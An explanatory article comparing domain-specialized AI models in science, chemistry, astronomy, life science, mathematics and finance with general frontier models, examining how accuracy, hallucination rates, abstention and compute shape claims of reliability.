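# Domain-specialized foundation models against general models: which proved more reliable

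## What was compared, and what counts as reliable

A domain-specialized foundation model is a large AI model that its developers have trained, wholly or in part, for one field, such as medicine, law, finance or science. A general model learns from broad data and serves many uses. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general models, and the most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. Since 2022, companies and laboratories have built specialized models hoping for more accurate answers and fewer invented ones. Whether they succeeded depends a good deal on what they compared and which errors they counted.

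Most of the systems compared are language models. During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Post-training then uses example answers, or rewards for good ones, to train the model to follow instructions. A developer can specialize the model at either stage, or leave the weights unchanged and specialize the software around them. A specialized product therefore does not always contain a specialized model. For example, a research tool sold only to law firms may run on a general model that nobody trained specifically for law.

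### Ways to specialize

*Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive* (2023), a survey, sorts specialization methods mainly by how much access to the model they need. It mentions that they could also be sorted by whether they are applied in pretraining, in later fine-tuning, or only when the model is used.

The most thorough way to specialize a model is to pretrain a new one from scratch on the field's own text. The developer then chooses everything, including the vocabulary, the fixed list of word pieces into which the model splits its input. Gu, Tinn and colleagues at Microsoft tried this in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020). BERT, a widely used general model at the time, had a vocabulary drawn from Wikipedia and books, and it split the common medical term "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase"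 into seven. The Microsoft model kept both words whole. It learned only from biomedical text, and it beat models that had started from BERT on a broad set of biomedical tasks. But a model trained from scratch gets nothing from earlier training, so the field has to supply enough text. The Microsoft team used PubMed, an index of biomedical literature that held over thirty million abstracts. Such a model also learns little outside its field. To limit that risk, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, its 2023 finance model, on text that was about half financial and half general.

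Continued pretraining takes a finished general model, called the base model, and trains it further in the same way on text from one field. This changes the weights but usually not the vocabulary or architecture. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, a second round of training in each of four areas. The benefit was larger where the new text differed more from RoBERTa's original training data. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 out of 100 on classifying why one computer science paper cites another, but stayed at 93.9 on sorting news stories by topic. The original training data had already included news. This suggests that continued pretraining should help less as general models are trained on more of each field's text.

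Continued pretraining also involves many updates, which increase the risk that a model loses general knowledge, according to *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024). Some developers mix general text back in to prevent this. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) report in *IKnow* that plain continued pretraining also makes a model worse at following instructions if it had already learned to follow them. This affects reliability because the model may then be worse at following instructions such as "answer only if you are sure."

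Post-training for a field changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main forms in medicine. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions paired with good answers, often with the reasoning written out. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones, as judged by a rule, another model or an expert's preference. Both methods change the model's weights. Answers written by physicians are expensive, so many teams use a stronger general model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, to write the examples. A medical model trained on those examples gets part of its skill from a general model, which makes comparisons between the two harder to interpret.

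Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged. Software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which described a system whose knowledge could be updated by replacing its document store. The model in that system was also trained to use the documents, but Ren and colleagues now class retrieval with the methods that keep the model frozen. The base model still matters, because a system that does not recognise a field's acronyms will search badly. Most specialized products add more software of this kind, known generally as a harness, which gives a model tools, files and instructions during a task.

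### Why builders expected specialization to help

Builders gave three main reasons for specializing: field vocabulary, curated sources and private data. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) gives all three, citing the complexity and terminology of finance, news from reputable sources, and an archive that Bloomberg's analysts had curated over forty years. Sellers used such reasons to promise better results. *Domain-Specific Language Models*, a page by the consultancy Gartner for corporate buyers and software vendors, offers "better performance, fewer hallucinations and lower risk" than general models. Earlier, the page warns that specialized models "run the risk of hallucination" and suggests looking at retrieval instead.

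Each of these reasons has some merit but is weaker than it looks. Gururangan and colleagues got their improvements without changing RoBERTa's vocabulary, which weakens the vocabulary argument. Curating the training text doesn't prevent all errors either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. These errors involve facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Dosages and case citations seem similar in this respect.

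Private data is the strongest argument of the three, though it supports giving a model access to the data, not necessarily training new weights. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) uses invoice coding as its example. A general model can read an invoice, but it can't identify which account a particular customer charges for lawn mowing. Fine-tuning on the customer's past invoices could supply that information, as could a retrieval system that fetches a few similar invoices each time.

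### The parts of reliability

Accuracy is the share of questions that a tool gets right. Fabrication, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is stating something false or unsupported as fact, such as citing an invented court case. Abstention is declining to answer, and a refusal is an abstention that the user sees. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as how well a tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain should be right.

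*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received. Retrieval makes this distinction necessary because a tool with a good document library may stop inventing documents but still misreport the ones it finds.

These measures can rank two tools in opposite orders. Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, tool A answers 95 and gets 85 right, while tool B answers 70 and gets 66 right.

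| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 85 of 100 (85%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 10 of 95 (10.5%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 10 of 15 (67%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 75 | 62 |

A has the higher accuracy, and B has the lower error rate among the answers it gave. The last two rows use the hallucination rate and net index from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions across six areas that include health and law. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) and the net index is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

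The net index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and A scores higher on it. If a wrong answer instead subtracts *k* times as much as a right one adds, A scores 85 − 10*k* and B scores 66 − 4*k*, so B scores higher once *k* exceeds about 3.2. No benchmark can determine the right *k*, because it depends on how the model is used. A hospital pharmacist would presumably set it well above 3.2, and someone looking for ideas well below.

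OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would rank o4-mini first. Kalai and colleagues blame such leaderboards for much of the hallucination problem. When "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing can only raise the score, so developers who optimize for the score produce models that guess.

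Abstaining can reduce hallucinations, but it leaves more questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained more often, so it hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions, which is safe but not very useful.

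A hallucination rate can also mislead readers who don't know its denominator. Jackson and colleagues list Claude 4.5 Haiku among their more reliable models, with a hallucination rate of 26% and accuracy of 16%. But the 26% is a share of the 84 questions in every 100 that the model did not get right, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. The chance that a given answer was false was therefore more than half, not 26%.

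The newest models still rank differently depending on the measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54). The test allows no search tools, so it measures the knowledge stored in a model's weights and cannot rank products that look things up.

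Tool A is right on 89.5% of the answers it gives. If it reported 89.5% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its user couldn't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, meaning whether right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones.

A single run can also overstate a model's reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, in groups of four closely related prompts. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts right on four tries each. For longer work such as a contract review, graders use a rubric, a checklist of points that the output should meet. A similarly strict measure is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the output meets every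 point.

### What "beats general models" can mean

"Domain-specialized models against general models" can refer to four different comparisons, which can give different results. For example, a medical model could beat the model it was built from, lose to the frontier model released the same month, and still be part of the product that doctors like best.

Comparing a specialized model with its own base shows what the extra training added. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) does this for ten medical language models. It optimizes prompts separately for each model, since a prompt tuned for the medical version could put its base at a disadvantage. Ideally, the comparison also includes a model given extra training on unrelated text. Gururangan and colleagues did this with RoBERTa on a task about chemicals and proteins. It scored 81.9 without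 further training, 84.2 after more training on biomedical papers, and 79.4 after more training on Amazon reviews, so the gain on that task came from the biomedical text rather than from extra training alone. This comparison isn't possible for a specialized model pretrained from scratch, because it has no base.

Someone choosing a tool needs to know how a specialized model compares with the general models available at the time. But this comparison mixes the effect of specialization with the effects of size and budget. A specialized model may do worse only because it is much smaller.

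Comparing a specialized model with later general models tests how long its advantage lasts. If the specialized model loses, its domain training may still have been useful, because the same training might also improve the newer base model. The newer model's score may also be inflated by contamination, meaning that an old benchmark's questions or answers were in its training data. Researchers usually check for this with private questions, which an exam published in full years ago doesn't have. Artificial Analysis compared scores on public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so contamination seems to matter little on that test.

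Finally, researchers compare whole products, such as OpenEvidence, an answer service for clinicians, and a general chatbot. The results help professionals decide which product to use, but they reveal little about the effect of specialized weights, because the document library, harness and refusal policy may also differ. If the specialized product could search a library of medical journals and the chatbot could not search at all, the test mostly measured the effect of access to that library.

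## Science: Galactica and the models that followed it

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew the public demo within three days. Galactica tested one of the main arguments for specialized models, that better sources make a better model, about as directly as anyone has. Meta pretrained it from scratch, so there is no base model to compare it with, only the general models of its time.

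### Galactica's training and test results

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) asked in *Galactica* whether a small, carefully chosen corpus could replace the huge web crawls used to train other language models. Their corpus held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. Most of the rest was code, reference works and databases of things like proteins and chemical compounds. The largest model had 120 billion parameters (weights) and went through the corpus a little over four times during training.

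The Galactica team put markers around every reference in the training text, with the paper's title and an author's surname between them. A user could then write a sentence, add the opening marker, and have the model predict which paper belonged there. The team also tried alphanumeric codes in place of titles. Titles were more accurate, but they made the smaller models more prone to hallucination, since a title is ordinary text that a model can make up.

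Galactica beat several larger general models. It got 68.2% right when asked to write out 434 well-known equations from their names, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. On the MATH set of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which has more than four times as many parameters.

But Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, beat Galactica on 12 of the 19 academic subjects for which the paper gives both scores, including astronomy (73.0% to 65.1%) and college biology (79.9% to 68.8%). Taylor and colleagues suspected that their corpus, made mostly of research papers, contained too little high-school science. They had also put practice questions for some of the benchmarks into the training data, and acknowledged that they had not separated the effect of those questions from that of the scientific text.

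The paper already contained a warning about reliability. Given 1,869 passages from real papers with the reference removed, the largest Galactica named the right paper 36.6% of the time. The best search tool in the comparison managed 8.2%, and Taylor and colleagues presented the result as a success. Still, nearly two in three predicted references were not the one the author had cited. Some of those would have been real papers, perhaps even suitable ones, so this isn't a fabrication rate. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Galactica scored 26% and Meta's general model OPT scored 21%. Taylor and colleagues concluded from Galactica's low score that bad training data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on the test. They called a layer that verifies a model's output "critical for production applications".

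### The demo, and why accurate text was not enough

Meta put the model online without such a layer. It advertised that Galactica could summarize literature, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles. An article carried by World Culture Pictorial describes error-riddled lecture notes on bone biology, failures at kindergarten arithmetic, and many references that the model had apparently invented. In it, the biologist Carl Bergstrom calls Galactica a "random bullshit generator". Al-Sibai, in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, dates the release to 15 November. Meta took the demo down on 17 November after an outcry over output that sounded plausible but was factually wrong, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

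A year later, Galactica's lead author said that a team of eight, overstretched at launch, had released the model straight from pretraining "without checks", in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2023). The lead author also complained that journalists had queried the model outside its domain. That is a fair objection to some of the mockery, but it doesn't explain the invented references, since the team had designed the model to predict citations, among other things.

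The better explanation lies in what pretraining rewards. For a text of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … the training procedure adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The sum falls as this probability rises, and it contains no term for whether a finished statement is true.

Suppose a sentence could plausibly cite any of twenty papers. A well-trained model spreads its probability over all twenty. It generates one likely token at a time, so it may combine the start of one title with the end of another. The resulting reference has the right format and vocabulary, and perhaps a real researcher's name, but the paper doesn't exist. In the training text, a reference always followed the opening marker, so the model had no examples of leaving the space empty. Training on accurate sources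 can make the likely continuations more scientific, but the model still has to guess when it hasn't learned the answer. This fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining on error-free text still produces errors.

The episode is strong evidence against the idea that training on curated text would eliminate fabrication. It doesn't show that specialization made fabrication worse, because general models had the same training objective.

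### Chemistry: training against a checker

Later chemistry models are better evidence for specialization, though they have to beat strong general models. ChemBench, which Adrian Mirza, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues published in 2025, compares language models with human chemists on more than 2,700 questions. On average, the best models outscored the best chemists in the study. The top scorer was OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model from 2024. The models still failed some basic tasks and were often overconfident, a problem that average scores don't measure.

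The research organization FutureHouse built ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters, by post-training a general model from the French company Mistral. Unlike Meta, it skipped pretraining on papers in the field. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes the training as alternating phases of imitation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that can check the answer. For example, if the task is to propose a molecule with a given formula, software can count the atoms. FutureHouse used about 640,000 problems for the training.

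On problems held out from training, ether0 did significantly better than frontier models, human experts and other specialized models, especially where it had to produce a molecule instead of choosing from a list. This is evidence that specialized weights can help, but the held-out problems resemble the ones ether0 trained on. The frontier models also date from the first half of 2025 at the latest, so the result doesn't show how ether0 would do against GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026. Its developers do not expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because the training data consisted mainly of organic molecules written as strings of characters. They also did not train it to use chemistry software, which many molecule designers rely on and which a general model can often call.

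### Astronomy: from recall to calculation

Before AstroSage, the AstroMLab group built a benchmark, *AstroMLab 1* (2024), with 4,425 multiple-choice questions drawn from a leading astronomy review journal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 85.0%. The astronomy models available then did no better than general models of similar size.

The 8-billion-parameter version of AstroMLab's AstroSage scored 80.9% on the astronomy benchmark, level with GPT-4o at 80.4%, though it is small enough to run on one graphics card (*AstroMLab 3*, 2024). A 70-billion-parameter version, adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1, scored 89.0%, which placed it among the top models on the benchmark (*AstroMLab 4*, 2025).

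*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) then used a harder test: problems from the US astronomy Olympiad from 2017 to 2026, which ask for derivations and numerical estimates. Each model answered 204 text-only questions once. GPT-5 compared the answers with the official solutions and gave each one 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Because GPT-5 might score related models too generously, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers from five of the models.

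| Model | Kind | Mean score, GPT-5 grading | Mean score, Claude grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0.681 | not graded |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General, open weights | 0.654 | 0.669 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General, open weights | 0.328 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General, open weights | 0.260 | not graded |

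AstroSage beat the general Llama model of the same size and generation by 0.07 points, so the astronomy training seems to have helped. GPT-5.5 beat AstroSage by 0.375 points, about five times that margin, without extra reasoning effort. With GPT-5 grading, AstroSage was level with GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third its size, but with Claude grading, it was clearly behind.

Even the gain from specialization is doubtful for the smaller models. Lama and colleagues report that AstroSage 8B scored 0.083 higher than Llama 3.1 8B, but that Llama model scored only 0.017 and appears to be the version without instruction training. An older, instruction-trained Llama of the same size scored 0.120, ahead of AstroSage's 0.101.

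The gap of 0.375 seems likely to come from a difference in what the two tests measure. Multiple-choice questions from review articles mostly test knowledge of astronomy, which AstroSage's extra training supplied. Olympiad problems also require long calculations, which general models got much better at between 2024 and 2026. Some models may have seen the Olympiad problems in training, since they are public, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Lama and colleagues rightly warn that they did not test domain adaptation itself, because nobody had given the strongest recent open models the same astronomy training.

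They also mention local deployment and control over data as reasons to prefer a specialized open model. But GPT-OSS 120B also has open weights, so an observatory that has to keep its data on its own machines can run that model, which scores about twice as high as AstroSage.

### Life science: specializing a frontier model

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind series comes close to the experiment that astronomy lacks, because OpenAI started from its own frontier model. The first version, announced in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), beat the general GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a biology research benchmark. The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two directly.

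| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| Predicting how changes affect lab experiments | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
| Applied life-science research (LifeSciBench) | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| Biology knowledge relevant to weapons risk | 81.1% | 78.3% | +2.8 |
| Picking out proteins that bind a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | +2.7 |
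| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
| Genomics data analysis | 21.6% | 20.4% | +1.2 |
| Designing DNA that binds given proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% | −0.2 |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |

Most of the gains are small. The two largest are on tests of practical laboratory work that use material OpenAI kept private or had experts write from their own experience. One would expect extra training to help most there, since public text contains little of this knowledge. The improvement didn't carry over to virology, on which OpenAI had not specifically trained the model.

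GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer, scored 49.6% on the unpublished protocols, closing more than half of the gap without any life-science training. Part of GPT-5.5's lower score may also reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on restricting access to vetted organizations to prevent misuse. It does not report how often GPT-5.5 declined to answer the test questions.

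The gap between the models also depends on how strictly answers are graded. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* counts a task as passed when an answer earns at least 70% of the rubric's points. By that measure, GPT-Rosalind, the specialized model, failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks. It passed 36.1%, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. That gap is wider than the one in the table, where the percentages appear to be average rubric scores.

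These are all tests of capability. The system card has no results on fabrication, calibration or abstention, so a biologist can't learn from it whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 invents fewer references than GPT-5.5. One of the April results is even less informative about reliability. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what RNA sequences do, but this was the best of ten submissions, and a researcher who gets ten answers still has to work out which one is good.

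General models have since improved again. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding, across five targets, for proteins designed by the company's general GPT-6 models. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-Rosalind-6, the third version of GPT-Rosalind in a little over six months. A developer with its own frontier model can afford to repeat the specialization each time the general model improves, but a university group that adapted Llama 3.1 usually can't.

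### Mathematics: reliability from a proof checker

Mathematics has gone further than the other sciences in replacing specialized systems with general ones and in making the results trustworthy. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a second specialized system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, compared with the nine hours human contestants get.

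A year later, general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the general model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check.

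AlphaProof nevertheless had an advantage over the 2025 models that wrote their proofs in prose. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A small, trusted program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from definitions and results it has already checked. A model can still invent a lemma, just as Galactica invented papers, but Lean then rejects the proof. During training, AlphaProof was rewarded only when Lean accepted its proof, much as ether0 learned from programs that checked its molecules. Human experts had to read and grade the 2025 models' proofs.

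General models can write Lean too, so this advantage doesn't depend on specialized weights. It matters more as these models take on questions nobody has answered, because a new result has no official solution to compare it with. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

If a proof is written in Lean, mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote it or know how often the model makes mistakes. The checker's result would be the same if a specialized system or a person had written the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

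## Finance: BloombergGPT against later general models

Finance has no automatic checker like Lean, although an analyst can often trace a figure back to a company filing. In March 2023, Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, described BloombergGPT, a large, well-documented attempt to turn a company's own data into a better model. Within months, other researchers had tested OpenAI's general models on several of the same tasks.

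### How BloombergGPT did against the models of its day

BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion of them. Wu and colleagues stopped training after about 53 days because the model was no longer getting better at predicting text it had not seen.

More than four-fifths of the financial half of BloombergGPT's training data came from web pages that Bloomberg had selected as financially relevant. Although Bloomberg had a forty-year archive, its own news and analysis made up only 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the whole corpus. A competitor with a good web crawler could probably have gathered much of the other financial data.

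Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models that anyone could download: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). They could not run GPT-3, so they quoted its published scores, which covered only general tests. They therefore did not compare BloombergGPT with GPT-3, the best-known general model of the time, on any finance task.

BloombergGPT scored highest on four of the five public finance tests. It beat the best of the three other models by 22 points on judging sentiment towards a company, 7 on answering questions about earnings reports, 3 on classifying headlines about gold, and less than 1 on judging the sentiment of news sentences. On picking out names in loan agreements, it scored 0.2 points below GPT-NeoX.

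The margins on Bloomberg's private sentiment tests were much larger. On news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the best rival scored 21.0. But random guessing between positive, negative and neutral should score about 33 or more, so the rivals were probably mishandling the labels, which Bloomberg had defined in its own way. "Positive" meant likely to raise long-term investor confidence, so news of job cuts could qualify. A clearer prompt might have closed part of the gap.

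Asking the models to give the stock ticker of each company mentioned in a text is a better test of financial knowledge. BloombergGPT averaged 64.8 on this task, and OPT averaged 58.8. When the models only had to find the names, BLOOM scored higher than BloombergGPT, 64.8 to 62.6.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same tasks

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested the July 2023 versions of both models on eight datasets. It compared the results with BloombergGPT's published scores and with those of small models fine-tuned for one task each. The table adds the best of the three models that Bloomberg originally compared with BloombergGPT. The last two rows give accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses correct items or returns wrong ones.

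| Task | Best of Bloomberg's rivals | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences (Financial PhraseBank) | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a company (FiQA) | 53 | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment towards a stock in tweets | – | – | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Names in loan agreements | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
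| Relations between entities in filings | – | – | 30 | 47 | 56 |
| Questions on earnings reports (FinQA) | – | – | 64 | 78 | 69 |
| The same as a conversation (ConvFinQA) | 36 | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks both were tested on, and ChatGPT beat it on three. Neither OpenAI model had special training for finance.

The 33-point gap on ConvFinQA probably understates GPT-4's advantage. Later questions in each conversation build on earlier answers. Bloomberg gave its model the correct earlier answers, whereas Li and colleagues made ChatGPT and GPT-4 continue from their own, including any mistakes. The comparison on headline classification is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues used a version of the data with six labels, while Bloomberg used nine. All the shared tests were public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training.

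The small fine-tuned models clearly outperformed GPT-4 on headlines, names and relations, roughly matched it on sentiment, and did much worse on questions that required calculation. Their lead depended on training data that closely matched the test. The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 82.7 after training on loan agreements similar to those in the test, but 17.2, far below GPT-4, after training on a general dataset.

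GPT-4 was still not a dependable analyst. It answered 78% of FinQA questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 91% for human experts. ChatGPT sometimes found the right inputs but failed at the last step. In one case it added $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million and got $3,672 million, which is $1 billion too high. Checking only the inputs against the filing would have missed the error.

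### How much the difference in compute explains

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. For BloombergGPT this gives:

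6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (569 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

Wu and colleagues report a higher total, 2.36 × 10²³ floating-point operations. To save memory, they discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which added about a third to the computation.

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the hardware and length of the run, and marks the estimate as low-precision. That is about 120 times the 6*ND* figure for BloombergGPT, or about 90 times Bloomberg's own total.

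GPT-4's wins over BloombergGPT are less surprising given the hundredfold gap in computation. BLOOM was trained with 2.24 times as much computation as BloombergGPT but scored lower on all five public finance tests. Training on financial text seems to have made up for a twofold disadvantage in computation, but not for a hundredfold one on most tasks.

Post-training probably also contributed to the gap, which compute alone can't explain. OpenAI had post-trained its models to follow instructions, while BloombergGPT had only been pretrained. On the PhraseBank sentences, BloombergGPT scored about the same as BLOOM and OPT, while ChatGPT scored 78 without any examples. BloombergGPT was trained on tens of billions of tokens of financial news, so it could presumably recognize good news for a company. Its low score more likely came from failing to do the task in the form the test required.

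The ratio also does not explain the headline results, where a fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4 by 9 points. Nor does it show how a model of GPT-4's size would have performed if trained on Bloomberg's archive, an experiment that would separate the effect of the data from the effect of scale.

A company in Bloomberg's position faced a widening gap in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, a general model released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 2,700 times BloombergGPT's 6*ND* figure. *FinGPT* (2023), which proposed a cheaper, open alternative, estimated that BloombergGPT had cost $2.67 million to train and noted that markets change quickly enough to make such a model outdated.

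### Tuning a small model for fifteen dollars

The cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix contains 16 million numbers. A rank-8 correction needs only a 4,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,000 matrix, or 64,000 numbers in all, so the training fits on modest hardware.

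In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025) used this method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning it for nine kinds of financial task took about 15 hours on four graphics cards and cost about $15. The $15 excludes Meta's spending on pretraining, so it isn't really comparable with Bloomberg's $2.7 million, but it is what a bank would have to pay. They also tuned Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite through Google's service for $162. The table shows accuracy on sentiment and headline classification.

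| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 81.1% | 68.7% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| FiQA | 72.3% | 46.6% | 81.3% | 88.1% |
| Financial news on Twitter | 73.3% | 70.0% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| News with GPT Instruction | 66.6% | 43.9% | 54.2% | 62.6% |
| Headlines about gold | 80.5% | 45.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |

Both tuned models beat GPT-4o on four of the five tests. The exception is a dataset whose name suggests that a GPT model helped to label it, which might favour GPT-4o.

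The project's website, FinLoRA, adds a version of FinGPT that scored 86.5% on PhraseBank and 97.0% on headlines. It also lists BloombergGPT at 51.1 and 82.2, but those are F1 scores from Bloomberg's 2023 paper, measured on Bloomberg's own test splits. BloombergGPT was given five examples in its prompt, while the tuned models had been trained on thousands. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that a $15 adaptation of Llama has more financial knowledge than BloombergGPT did.

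Wang and colleagues also seem to have got less out of the untuned models than they could have. Their untuned Llama scored 22.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is slightly worse than random guessing. The prompts or the exact-match grading probably caused this, and may have lowered GPT-4o's scores too. GPT-4o's F1 on FiQA was 77, whereas the older GPT-4 scored 88 in tests by Li and colleagues, the same as the tuned Llama. The test sentences differed somewhat, but the tuned Llama's lead over GPT-4o on FiQA may be due more to prompting than to tuning. The lead on headlines looks more solid, since fine-tuned models scored 95 or more in both studies and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o scored above 86.

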